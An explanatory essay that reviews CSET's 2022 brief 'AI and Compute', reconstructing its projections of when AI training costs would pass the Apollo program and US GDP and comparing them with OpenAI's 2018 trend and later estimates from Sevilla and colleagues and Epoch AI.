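# CSET's 2022 Report "AI and Compute" and Its Case That Training Costs Would End Rapid Compute Growth

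## The 2018 compute trend and the report that said it must end

In 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published *AI and Compute*, an issue brief by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser on the computing power used to train the largest AI models. An earlier OpenAI analysis, also titled *AI and compute* (2018), reported that this computing power had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Lohn and Musser argued that this growth could continue for at most two or three more years, because the cost of training a single model would soon exceed the yearly cost of the Apollo program. After that, they wrote, progress in AI would have to come more from better algorithms and the people able to write them.

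### Compute and its units

A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses a fixed procedure to combine an input with a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and produce an output. Training sets the parameters. A computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a huge number of examples. Using the finished model is called inference. A single use takes far less computation than training, but the uses add up, and Lohn and Musser cite a claim by the chipmaker Nvidia that inference accounts for 80 to 90 percent of the computing in AI applications.

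In this trend, "compute" means the total number of arithmetic operations in the single training run that produces the finished model. The count excludes earlier experiments and all later use of the model.

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means FLOP per second, a speed and not an amount.) Even the small training runs of 2012 took hundreds of quadrillions of operations, so both OpenAI and CSET counted in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work that a machine performing 10^15 operations a second gets through in a day:

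10^15 × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

A petaFLOPS-day, like a kilowatt-hour, is a quantity found by multiplying a rate by a time. Lohn and Musser estimate that a standard 2021 laptop would need about a year to do one petaFLOPS-day. Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, which is several millennia of laptop time, or a little over a week on what was then the world's fastest supercomputer. The largest training run known to the research group Epoch AI in mid-2026 was that of xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or close to 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days.

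A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(m/T) over m months. A doubling time of 3.4 months therefore means growth of 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5-fold, a year. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, implies only 1.4-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's estimate for leading language models since 2020, as of November 2026, is a doubling every 5.2 months, or fivefold growth a year. Over five years, Moore's law gives a factor of about 6, the 5.2-month doubling time about 3,000, and the 3.4-month doubling time about 200,000.

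### How OpenAI measured the trend

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published OpenAI's analysis on the company's blog on 16 May 2018. They believed that better algorithms, more data and more compute drive AI forward, and that only compute is easy to count. They counted compute per model because they thought this was a better guide to how powerful the best models were than the speed of one chip or the size of the biggest data centre.

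OpenAI's chart showed fifteen systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had developers who had disclosed enough for an estimate. The series begins with AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the boom in deep learning. It ends with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, programs from the laboratory DeepMind that learned board games by playing against themselves. The systems in between include ones for speech, translation and video games.

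The second criterion was loose. The chart includes DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, at 0.000027 petaFLOPS-days, about 200 times less than AlexNet. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models, is not on the chart. OpenAI listed that paper separately, at 0.089 petaFLOPS-days, among six important results that had needed only modest compute. So the trendline describes a hand-picked set of famous and mostly expensive experiments rather than AI research in general.

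For each system OpenAI used one of two methods, and both where it could. The first counts operations directly. It takes the number of multiply-and-add steps the network performs on one example, multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations, and multiplies by 3 because a training step also has to run backwards through the network to work out the adjustments, which costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The result then goes up by the number of examples and by the number of times the training passes through them all. For AlexNet:

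1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP ≈ 0.0054 petaFLOPS-days

(The rounded inputs as printed give slightly more, about 0.0056.)

The second method needs no knowledge of the network's internals. It multiplies the number of chips by their advertised speed and by the days of training, then scales the product down, because no chip runs at its advertised speed for long. The share of that speed which a real training run achieves is the utilisation, and OpenAI usually assumed 33 percent for graphics chips, from its own experience. AlexNet's developers had reported five to six days on two such chips:

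2 chips × 0.00158 petaFLOPS × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaFLOPS-days

The two answers differ by about 7 percent, which is closer than the method can be expected to get. For Neural Architecture Search, a 2016 project that used a network to design other networks, counting operations gave 22 petaFLOPS-days and chip time gave 31. The figure for Google's translation system includes a guess. The published experiment had used far less data than the production version, so OpenAI multiplied by the square root of 1,000, about 32, to account for the difference. OpenAI said it aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

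The line of best fit through the fifteen points doubled every 3.4 months, and compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves the wording of the post's first version, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for compute and 18 months for Moore's law. The fitted value for compute was 3.43 months.

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaFLOPS-days. Dividing by either AlexNet figure gives between 320,000 and 345,000, close to the reported factor of 300,000. That factor is a little over 18 doublings, or one about every 3.4 months over the 61 months from September 2012 to October 2017. Measurement error would change this rate only slightly. If OpenAI's estimate were too low by a factor of three for AlexNet and too high by the same factor for AlphaGo Zero, the doubling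 time would still be about four months. With only fifteen points, the choice of systems probably affected the slope more than any measurement error.

OpenAI attributed the growth in compute mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them, though chips also improved over the same years. AlexNet ran on two chips. Typical large results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight, and those from 2014 to 2016 used ten to a hundred. By 2017, new training techniques and specialised hardware, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), had raised the practical limit again. A trend driven by better chips can continue as long as engineers keep improving them, but one that depends on buying more chips must eventually stop because budgets are limited.

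In a 2019 addendum, Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and the perceptron, an early neural network. Compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, in step with Moore's law, so the 3.4-month doubling time had lasted only about six years. OpenAI still thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term.

### The CSET brief

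CSET opened in early 2019 within Georgetown's School of Foreign Service to give policymakers analysis of new technologies and how they affect security. Open Philanthropy announced a founding grant of $55 million over five years in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, with the money coming from its programme on the risks of advanced AI. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Later grants took the total past $100 million, by which time the centre had more than 50 full-time staff. CSET writes for officials and legislators, which helps explain why "AI and Compute", a paper about chip prices, ends with advice on visas and education.

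The two authors had different backgrounds, according to CSET's profiles *Andrew Lohn* and *Micah Musser*. Lohn has a doctorate in electrical engineering and worked on materials and nanotechnology at Sandia National Laboratories, NASA and Hewlett Packard before turning to cybersecurity and AI at the RAND Corporation. Musser had a degree in government with a focus on political theory. When the brief came out in January 2022, Lohn was a senior fellow and Musser a research analyst on CSET's CyberAI Project. Lohn later served on the National Security Council staff in 2023 and 2024, and by April 2026 he was leading the project, according to *Drew Lohn Bio* (2026) from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

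Lohn and Musser thanked several specialists in the field for comments on the brief, including Sastry, Jared Kaplan, Deepak Narayanan and Neil Thompson. Kaplan was first author of the 2020 OpenAI paper on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute. Narayanan had led work on training very large models across thousands of chips, and Thompson had already argued that deep learning was running into computational limits.

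"AI and Compute" argues that three limits would prevent the 3.4-month doubling trend from continuing: training is expensive, the supply of AI chips is finite, and a very large model has to be spread over so many processors that the traffic between them becomes hard to manage. Experts might disagree about which limit would take effect first, but Lohn and Musser thought it "almost certain" that developers could not overcome all three well enough to maintain the old rate. They expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest, and thought it might have broken already. Progress would then depend on more efficient algorithms and hardware, and on fitting methods to particular problems. Their example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which had needed only a few weeks of training on 16 TPUs. They therefore recommended that governments seeking progress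 prioritize talent over simply outspending rivals on compute.

Lohn and Musser called the rate of compute growth unsustainable, but they expected the compute in future models to keep growing and thought the trend would probably slow rather than end abruptly. They took the rate from OpenAI's fit, in which compute doubled every 3.4 months. A month later, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) described the brief as an extrapolation of training costs from that doubling time.

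### What kind of argument this is

CSET's "AI and Compute" argues by reductio ad absurdum. If the trend continued, a training run would eventually cost more than the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States. Nobody can believe that, so the report concludes that the trend will not continue.

Carey had made a similar argument less than two months after OpenAI's post. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Compute was growing tenfold roughly every year, while the price of a unit of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He set the ceiling at $200 billion, about 1 percent of US GDP, which is comparable to the share the country spent on the Manhattan Project. At those rates, the cost would rise 20,000-fold and reach the ceiling in five to six years. A private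 company with $20 billion to spend would reach its limit after about four. Allowing for a large and sudden fall in the price of chips, Carey concluded that the trend could last between 3.5 and 10 years from 2018.

Stripped of the particular figures, the calculation is one line. If a training run costs C today, the most that anyone would pay is L, and costs double every T months, then the trend reaches its ceiling after

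t = T × log2(L / C) months

The projected end date depends on the logarithm of the cost ceiling and of the starting cost, so large errors in either move it only slightly. If the estimate of either is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by 3.3 doublings, which is 11 months if T is 3.4. At that rate, even if a government would pay ten times more than the report assumes, the trend would last less than a year longer.

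Unlike an error in the budget, an error in the doubling time, T, proportionally changes how long costs take to reach the ceiling. If the ceiling is a million times today's cost, costs must double about 20 times to reach it. That takes 5 years and 8 months if they double every 3.4 months, and 8 years and 8 months if they double every 5.2 months. Lohn and Musser had borrowed their figure for T.

Even if every input is right, such an argument gives only a latest date for the end of one particular growth rate. After that, growth might slow from 11.5-fold a year to fivefold, or it might stop altogether. Concluding that progress will have to come from elsewhere requires a further premise about how much of past progress came from compute.

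Ben Garfinkel had supplied such a premise three years before the brief, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*. He pointed out that if compute had been growing faster than people realised, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they supposed, and the growth behind that progress was also less sustainable. If compute was a main driver of progress, as OpenAI held, the natural forecast was that AI progress would slow. Garfinkel thought this was close to the default interpretation, since in other sciences, such as drug development, people nearly always take fast-rising research inputs as a bad sign for future progress. He allowed that AI might be an exception, but wanted to hear the reasons.

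## How the report projected training costs against national budgets and GDP

To estimate when the 3.4-month doubling trend would end, Lohn and Musser priced computation at the rental rate for Google's TPU v3, which they considered one of the most cost-efficient accelerators on the market in 2021. They initially assumed that this price would stay constant and that anyone willing to pay it could rent as many chips as they wanted, but later relaxed both assumptions. They priced only the training run, excluding any computing needed to generate or prepare the data.

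### The price of one petaFLOPS-day

A TPU v3 could perform up to 420 teraFLOPS, or 0.42 petaFLOPS, according to InfoQ (2021). Running without pause at that speed, it would finish one petaFLOPS-day in

1 / 0.42 = 2.38 days ≈ 57 hours

What Google rented out under that name was a board of four chips, with eight processor cores between them. Google charged $32 an hour for 32 cores, according to Data Center Knowledge's *You Can Now Rent an Entire AI Supercomputer from Google Cloud*, so one board cost $8 an hour:

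57.1 hours × $8 ≈ $457

Lohn and Musser rounded this to $450. At that rate, GPT-3, which used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, would have cost $1.65 million to train. They thought an outside estimate of $4.6 million was probably closer to the truth, but said they had kept their own figure low to avoid overstating how fast costs were rising.

The report's cost projection starts from a hypothetical model, larger than any known at the time, that matches the compute trendline at the end of 2021. GPT-3 had used less compute than the trendline predicted. When GPT-3 was released in 2020, the trendline stood at 20,000 petaFLOPS-days, which would have cost $9.4 million. By the end of 2021, between five and six doublings later, it had reached just over one million petaFLOPS-days, which would have cost more than $450 million.

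### When the line crosses each benchmark

Lohn and Musser compared the rising cost of training with three scientific projects and with US GDP. The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory for fusion research, cost $3.5 billion. The search for the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, cost an estimated $13.25 billion. They put a year of the Apollo program at $450 billion in today's money. They projected GDP from its 2019 level at 3 percent growth a year, which gives about $26 trillion by the middle of 2026.

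With a starting cost C of $457 million at the end of 2021, a doubling time T of 3.4 months and each benchmark in turn as the ceiling L, the formula t = T × log2(L / C) reproduces all four of the published dates:

| Benchmark | Cost | Doublings needed | Months after end of 2021 | Date given by Lohn and Musser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility | $3.5 billion | 2.9 | 10 | October 2022 |
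| Higgs boson search | $13.25 billion | 4.9 | 17 | May 2023 |
| Apollo, one year | $450 billion | 9.9 | 34 | October 2024 |
| US GDP | about $26 trillion | 15.8 | 54 | June 2026 |

The assumed rate of economic growth hardly changes the date when projected training costs reach GDP. Lohn and Musser also tried rates of 2 and 5 percent a year, and the two dates differ by only about a month.

Lohn and Musser thought that even a training run as expensive as the search for the Higgs boson was improbable in the near term. Yet their deadline of two to three years falls around the time when the projected cost of a run would match that of the Apollo program, well after it would match that of the Higgs search. The deadline therefore allows for a single run costing 34 times as much as one they already found improbable. With costs doubling every 3.4 months, this allowance adds only 17 months.

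### Adding falling prices

Computation usually gets cheaper, so Lohn and Musser tested whether falling prices would allow the trend to continue. The brief includes only the resulting dates, but a short formula approximates all of them.

Suppose that the compute in the largest training run doubles every 3.4 months while the cost of one operation halves every h months. After t months, the run needs 2^(t/3.4) times as many operations, and each costs 2^(−t/h) times what it did at the start. The total cost is therefore

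C(t) = C(0) × 2^(t/3.4 − t/h)

and it doubles every

T = 1 / (1/3.4 − 1/h) months

If compute per dollar doubles every four years (h = 48 months), the cost of training doubles every T = 1 / (0.294 − 0.021) = 3.66 months. The cost then takes 58 months instead of 54 to grow from $457 million to the size of US GDP, which is 15.8 doublings.

| Compute per dollar doubles every | Cost of largest run doubles every | GDP date from the formula | GDP date given by Lohn and Musser |
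|---|---|---|---|
| never | 3.40 months | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| 4 years | 3.66 months | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| 2 years | 3.96 months | March 2027 | May 2027 |
| 1 year | 4.74 months | April 2028 | by the end of the decade |

The formula gives dates a month or two earlier than the report's in the four-year and two-year cases. Lohn and Musser may have started the price decline somewhat before the end of 2021, which would explain the gap.

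Falling prices make little difference because they fall much more slowly than compute was projected to grow. Even if the price of computation halved every year, the cost of the largest training run would pass GDP less than two years later than it would with constant prices. The price would have to halve about every six months to delay that until the end of 2031, and every 3.4 months to hold the cost of the largest run steady. Lohn and Musser cite an average of one halving every 2.3 years since the 1940s, with a slower rate of one every three to five years in the decade before they wrote.

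### How fast compute was getting cheaper

Lohn and Musser gave three reasons for considering constant prices realistic. A Wikipedia list of the cheapest hardware for a given speed showed no improvement since 2017. Amazon's GPU rental prices had not changed since 2017, nor had Google's since 2019, apart from one small chip. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, offered only 5 percent more computation per dollar than the V100, released in 2017.

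The comparison of rental prices is weak evidence because it follows the same chips over time, while customers get cheaper computation mainly by moving to newer chips that do more work in an hour. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* still listed the V100 at $2.48 an hour, the same price that Lohn and Musser had quoted nearly five years earlier.

The A100 comparison involves a newer chip, but it uses the chip's speed for 32-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up 32 binary digits. GPT-3's developers had trained it with 16-bit numbers, which need half the memory and allow faster calculation. The TPU v3's 420 teraFLOPS is also a 16-bit speed. So Lohn and Musser based their starting price on 16-bit arithmetic but used 32-bit speeds as evidence for flat prices.

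"AI and Compute" stated that Nvidia's newest processors could train models two to three times faster than those of 2017 by using less precise numbers, but predicted that such savings would soon run out. At the report's prices, an A100 cost 19 percent more to rent than a V100, so a two- to threefold gain in speed would mean 1.7 to 2.5 times as much training per dollar after three years, or a doubling every 2.2 to 4 years. This is much faster than "flat", but within the range the report tested.

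Later data suggest a rate slightly faster than that range. Chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. With h at 20.4 months, the cost of the largest run doubles every 4.08 months and passes US GDP in about May 2027, eleven months later than with constant prices.

Epoch AI calculated this figure by adding up the computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter, dividing it by what buyers paid for them in constant 2025 dollars, and fitting a trend to the twelve quarters from 2023 to 2025. The 90 percent range for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which puts the GDP date between February and August 2027. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A constant price was therefore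 a fair approximation for 2023 and the first half of 2024, and when prices began to fall quickly, the trendline was only months from Lohn and Musser's Apollo date.

Epoch AI's measure uses purchase prices, whereas "AI and Compute" used rental prices. Epoch AI's measure also multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so it doesn't count gains from switching to less precise arithmetic. In practice, halving the number of bits can about double the operations a chip performs. This one-time saving would offset about one doubling of cost, or roughly four months of growth.

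Rental prices for Google's own chips allow a more direct comparison. In 2025, Google Cloud's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)* listed Trillium, the sixth generation, at $2.70 per chip-hour. Google Cloud gives each chip's peak 16-bit speed as 918 teraFLOPS, so a petaFLOPS-day takes 26 hours and costs about $71. The 2021 cost was $457, or 6.5 times as much, and the ratio is almost the same for customers who commit to three years. Over a little under four years, the price therefore halved roughly every 16 or 17 months, which would move the GDP date to about August 2027. The price probably fell more slowly than this, since Google had already been renting out the TPU v3 for about three years when Lohn and Musser used it.

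### Errors in the starting cost

The starting cost is a price multiplied by a quantity of compute, and both figures are disputable. But a tenfold error in either would shift every projected date by only about 11 months if prices stay constant, or 14 months if they fall at Epoch AI's rate.

Lohn and Musser assumed 100 percent utilisation, although they wrote that researchers could hope for 30 to 50 percent at best. At those rates, costs would be two to three times higher than they calculated, and every projected date would come three to six months earlier.

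The higher estimate for GPT-3 is consistent with this, since the run would have cost $4.6 million on TPUs at 36 percent utilisation. But Li calculated it differently in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post for the GPU rental company Lambda. Li divided the 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP of GPT-3's training by 28 teraFLOPS for a V100, which gave 355 years on a single GPU, and priced that time at $1.50 an hour. The V100 has circuits for machine learning that raise its peak speed to 112 teraFLOPS, but Li left them out because developers were unlikely to get their full benefit. This is equivalent to assuming that the chips ran at a quarter of their peak speed.

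Lohn and Musser's price was probably less of an underestimate than they believed, judging by other figures in the brief. In their analysis of chip supply, they used a speed of 163 teraFLOPS, which engineers had measured on A100s in real training. At that speed a petaFLOPS-day takes 147 hours, which costs $433 at their A100 price of $2.939 an hour. By late 2021, then, a developer renting these newer GPUs could get a petaFLOPS-day of real training for $433, slightly less than the $457 that Lohn and Musser had calculated from an older chip's theoretical speed. The $4.6 million estimate also reflects that older chip.

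The projection also depends on the use of cloud prices. Lohn and Musser argued that these were a reasonable measure because cloud companies worked on fairly narrow margins and most large AI projects had rented their computing anyway. Rental prices also cover buildings, cooling and maintenance, which chip buyers pay for separately. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with a bottom-up estimate of what owners pay and found that cloud prices gave costs about twice as high on average. Carey had guessed in 2018 that Google's internal costs might be as little as a tenth of what it charged the public. If costs are half as high as the report assumed, its projected dates fall 3.4 months later. If they are a tenth as high, the dates fall 11 months later.

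The owner's cost in this comparison is amortised, so it includes only the value that the hardware loses during the training run, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose value as fast as newer ones improve, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. A chip worth $10,000 at the start of a three-month run would lose about $800. Buying the hardware outright costs 10 to 100 times more than the amortised figure. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, the ratio was about 20.

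Which of these costs is right depends on what happens to the chips after the training run. Amortisation makes sense if other projects will use them. But on the trendline, compute grows 11.5 times each year, so last year's chips could do less than a tenth of this year's training in the same time, and someone would have to buy new chips for nearly all the rest. A cloud company might buy them, but only if it expected enough customers after the run. If the developer had to pay the full purchase price, its bill would be roughly 5 to 50 times the cloud estimate, and training costs would reach the same levels 8 to 19 months earlier.

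The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Cottier and colleagues estimated that total compute, including experiments and failed attempts, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Counting the extra compute would bring the projected dates forward by up to seven months. Cottier and colleagues also found that research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of total development cost for the four models they examined in detail, but salaries are unlikely to grow elevenfold every year, so they would soon become a small share of the total.

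These adjustments all concern the price of compute, but the starting quantity is also uncertain because it depends on the height of the fitted line. If Lohn and Musser had started from GPT-3's actual 3,640 petaFLOPS-days instead of the 20,000 on their line, every date would have been about eight months later. A line of the same slope through AlphaGo Zero would have made the dates about 20 months earlier, because AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaFLOPS-days in October 2017, when their line, extended backwards, gives only about 34.

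Even combined, the adjustments have little effect on when training costs would reach GDP. Starting from GPT-3, with an owner's costs and Epoch AI's price trend, the date is the summer of 2028. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, with 30 percent utilisation and constant prices, it is the spring of 2024. The starting costs differ by a factor of about 2,000, but the dates are only a little more than four years apart. Changing the 3.4-month doubling time, which was already in doubt when the brief came out, could move the dates much further.

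### The Apollo figure

The brief overstates the cost of the Apollo program, which it uses as a benchmark for training costs. Lohn and Musser put the program's yearly cost at 2.2 percent of GDP, which they convert to about $450 billion today. Their source, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), is an analysis written for US legislators. It lists 2.2 percent as Apollo's share of federal spending in its peak year and 0.4 percent as its share of GDP. The two percentages are in adjacent columns, so Lohn and Musser probably took the number from one and the label from the other.

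The dollar amounts confirm the lower share. In 1966, the peak year, Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion, according to Stine. Carey gives US GDP for that year as $815 billion, so Apollo took 0.37 percent of it and NASA as a whole 0.55 percent. Over its fourteen years, Apollo cost $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Even after adjusting for inflation since then, that total is far below the $450 billion that Lohn and Musser give for a single year.

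The report's figure implies a GDP of about $20.5 trillion, so Apollo's peak-year share of 0.4 percent would be $82 billion. That is about 2.5 doublings below $450 billion, or eight months on the trendline, so the cost of a training run would have passed Apollo's peak year in February 2024 instead of October 2024. Using the larger GDP of 2021 would raise the benchmark to about $92 billion and delay the date by about two weeks. The cost would have passed the program's average annual spending, $7 billion in 2008 dollars, in early 2023.

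Carey's ceiling of 1 percent of GDP has a similar weakness. Carey based it on the Manhattan Project, but the passage quoted in support divides three years of spending by one year's GDP. Stine puts the project's spending in its peak year at 0.4 percent of GDP, the same as Apollo's. At 0.4 percent, the ceiling would fall from $200 billion to $80 billion, and projected training costs would reach it five to seven months earlier.

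With the correction, the trendline reaches Apollo's cost sooner, but that cost is also less convincing as a limit. Lohn and Musser's argument depends on finding a sum that nobody would pay, and the United States has paid 0.4 percent of its GDP in a year for a single research project at least twice, so reaching $82 billion would not by itself show that the trend had to stop. A cost of $450 billion is a better candidate for a ceiling because, as a share of GDP, it is more than five times what either project took at its height. October 2024 can stand as the date when the trendline reaches $450 billion, though that figure is unrelated to Apollo.

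## Whether compute was still doubling every 3.4 months, and how forecasters revised the date

Slower growth would delay the dates in the CSET brief by years. Lohn and Musser took $457 million as their starting cost. If that cost doubles every 3.4 months, a single training run would cost as much as US GDP in June 2026. The date moves to mid-2029 if the cost doubles every 5.7 months, and to mid-2036 if it doubles every 10.7 months. Sevilla and colleagues published these two slower rates as estimates for compute in February 2022, a month after the brief came out.

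The date in the brief is therefore only as good as its claim that compute was still doubling every 3.4 months.

### GPT-3 against the trendline

Lohn and Musser wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3". Their own figures imply slower growth. In the executive summary they put GPT-3's compute at 600,000 times AlexNet's, which is a little over 19 doublings in the 92 months between the two models, or one every 4.8 months. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have grown about 140 million-fold.

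The shortfall looks smaller against OpenAI's fitted line, because that line passes well below AlexNet. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, while the line gives 20,000 for that date, which puts GPT-3 about eight months behind. But against a line of the same slope drawn through AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 was about 28 months behind.

The brief also cites a 2021 estimate, by engineers working on Nvidia's Megatron language models, that training a trillion-parameter model would take 42,000 petaFLOPS-days. Lohn and Musser calculated that such a model, if released in October 2021, would have been a year behind the trendline. No one released one then, and the largest comparable model announced that autumn, Megatron-Turing NLG, had about half as many parameters. Its developers didn't say how long they had trained it. Even the hypothetical model would have meant 11.5-fold growth in the 17 months after GPT-3,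 which is again a doubling every 4.8 months.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend might already have started to slow. Yet they began their cost projection on the trendline, at just over a million petaFLOPS-days, about 24 times the estimate for the trillion-parameter model and 275 times what GPT-3 had used. The first known training run of roughly that size was for Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, about two years after the report. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) cites Epoch AI's estimate of 8 × 10^25 FLOP for that run, or 930,000 petaFLOPS-days.

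### A stall, or a slower trend

Lyzhov (2021), whose analysis Sevilla and colleagues summarise, had already added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and argued that growth stalled after OpenAI published its post. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017, though the figures of 3,640 petaFLOPS-days for GPT-3 and 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero give a ratio closer to two. With either ratio, compute had doubled at most once in 31 months, when the 3.4-month trend predicted nine doublings.

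Sevilla and colleagues express Lyzhov's result as a doubling time of more than two years. If the computing power a dollar buys also doubles in about that time, the largest training run does not get more expensive from year to year, and CSET's argument that rising costs would end the growth does not apply.

However, Lyzhov's comparison depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero, which used an extraordinary amount of compute for its time. OpenAI's series ended with the AlphaGo programs, which made its trend line steeper. Starting a series with them makes later growth look slower. These few models help explain why OpenAI found such fast growth before 2018 and Lyzhov found so little afterwards.

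Sevilla and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting a larger sample of 123 machine-learning systems published between 1952 and 2022, about three times as many as earlier datasets contained. Each system had to include a learning component, report experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations or clear historical importance. The researchers used their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards, which were too new for the notability test. When developers hadn't published a compute figure, the researchers estimated it with OpenAI's two methods, counting only the final training run.

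They then left out a few systems that used far less compute than their contemporaries and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeated the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data, multiplying each estimate by a random factor between a half and two.

The estimated doubling time for 2012 to 2022 was 5.7 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.9 to 6.7 months. A separate estimate covered "large-scale" models, which began with AlphaGo in late 2015 and used far more compute than other systems of their time. Their estimated doubling time was 10.7 months, with a wider interval of 7.9 to 25.6 months because the group had only 19 models.

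To find out why OpenAI's figure was so different, they divided their data at the end of 2017, where OpenAI's series stopped:

| Period | All systems | Regular-scale systems | Large-scale systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months | 4.5 months | 3.0 months (from September 2015) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 months | 4.2 months | 8.7 months |
| Whole period | 5.7 months | 5.7 months | 10.7 months (from September 2015) |

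The doubling time in the first row is close to OpenAI's 3.4 months and is based on twice as many systems, so OpenAI had described the trend correctly for the period it covered. The mistake was to extrapolate the trend beyond that period.

Growth over the whole period is slower than in either part because the trend drops between the two fitted lines. For all systems, the first line ends at about 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. Much of the difference between the doubling times of 3.4 and 5.7 months therefore comes from this drop around 2018, after which compute grew again at close to the old rate. An extrapolation from the 2017 line does not account for the drop.

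Sevilla and colleagues considered two explanations. One was that a single trend had slowed from a doubling every four months to one every five. The other was that large companies had started a separate trend in late 2015 by spending much more on a few flagship projects, and OpenAI had fitted one line through both kinds of system. They preferred the second, partly because a single trend did not fit what happened after 2017, and partly because the flagship projects had unusually large budgets. They cite estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $12 million for AlphaStar.

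The researchers admit that their two-trend explanation has a weakness, because they first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. Other thresholds gave similar results, with doubling times of 10.3 to 11.6 months. Removing AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero also changed the estimate for systems that set a new record for compute between 2016 and 2022. The doubling time fell from 8.5 months to 7.5 months, and the line fitted the data much better.

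The large-scale trend is the relevant one for an argument about the world's most expensive training run, but it was also the least certain. In early 2022, the data could support a doubling time for the largest models from about 8 months to more than two years, but gave little support to 3.4 months.

Lohn and Musser were therefore right that the trend would not last and to suspect that it had already ended. But costs on the scale of a national budget cannot have ended it, because the largest runs at the time cost millions or tens of millions of dollars, hundreds of times less than the search for the Higgs boson. Sevilla and colleagues suggested other causes for slower growth in the largest models: the global chip shortage, the difficulty of building computing clusters, the budgets of individual laboratories, and large models that companies had kept secret. They did not establish which mattered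 most.

CSET still described growth in the computing needs of the largest models as "slowing down" when it announced a later talk by Musser, *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI*. This was accurate compared with 2012 to 2018, but growth was faster than in the two and a half years before GPT-3, when the record for training compute had hardly moved.

### Eight years instead of three

The headline projection in "AI and Compute" assumes a fixed doubling time and constant prices, so it is closer to an upper bound than to a forecast. Lohn and Musser tested falling prices, but they published no projection with slower compute growth, which would have changed the date much more.

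Epoch AI supplied one later in 2022. Its researchers accepted the reasoning of Carey and of Lohn and Musser, but they reran Carey's calculation with compute doubling every six months and asked how long that could go on before growth fell back to the pace of Moore's law. Their answer depended on how quickly computation got cheaper:

| Scenario | Time for price to fall tenfold | Cost of largest run doubles every | Extra time from specialised chips | Trend lasts another | Weight |
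|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | 7.0 months | very little | 8 years | 75% |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | 7.9 months | 3 years | 12 years | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 10.3 months | 6 years | 18 years | 5% |

The third column applies the earlier formula for falling prices to a six-month doubling time. Without the extra years for specialised chips, the cost doubles about 14 times in every scenario, rising roughly 15,000-fold. The scenarios have nearly the same budget limit but differ in how fast developers approach it.

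With these weights the average is a little over nine years, so the fast trend would last until about 2031. Even the bearish scenario runs to 2030, whereas Lohn and Musser had expected the trend to break by 2024 or 2025. The estimates concern different trends, and Epoch AI agreed with Lohn and Musser that a 3.4-month doubling could not last. But a reader of the brief who expected compute growth to fade by the middle of the decade would have been badly misled, because compute was still growing fourfold every year.

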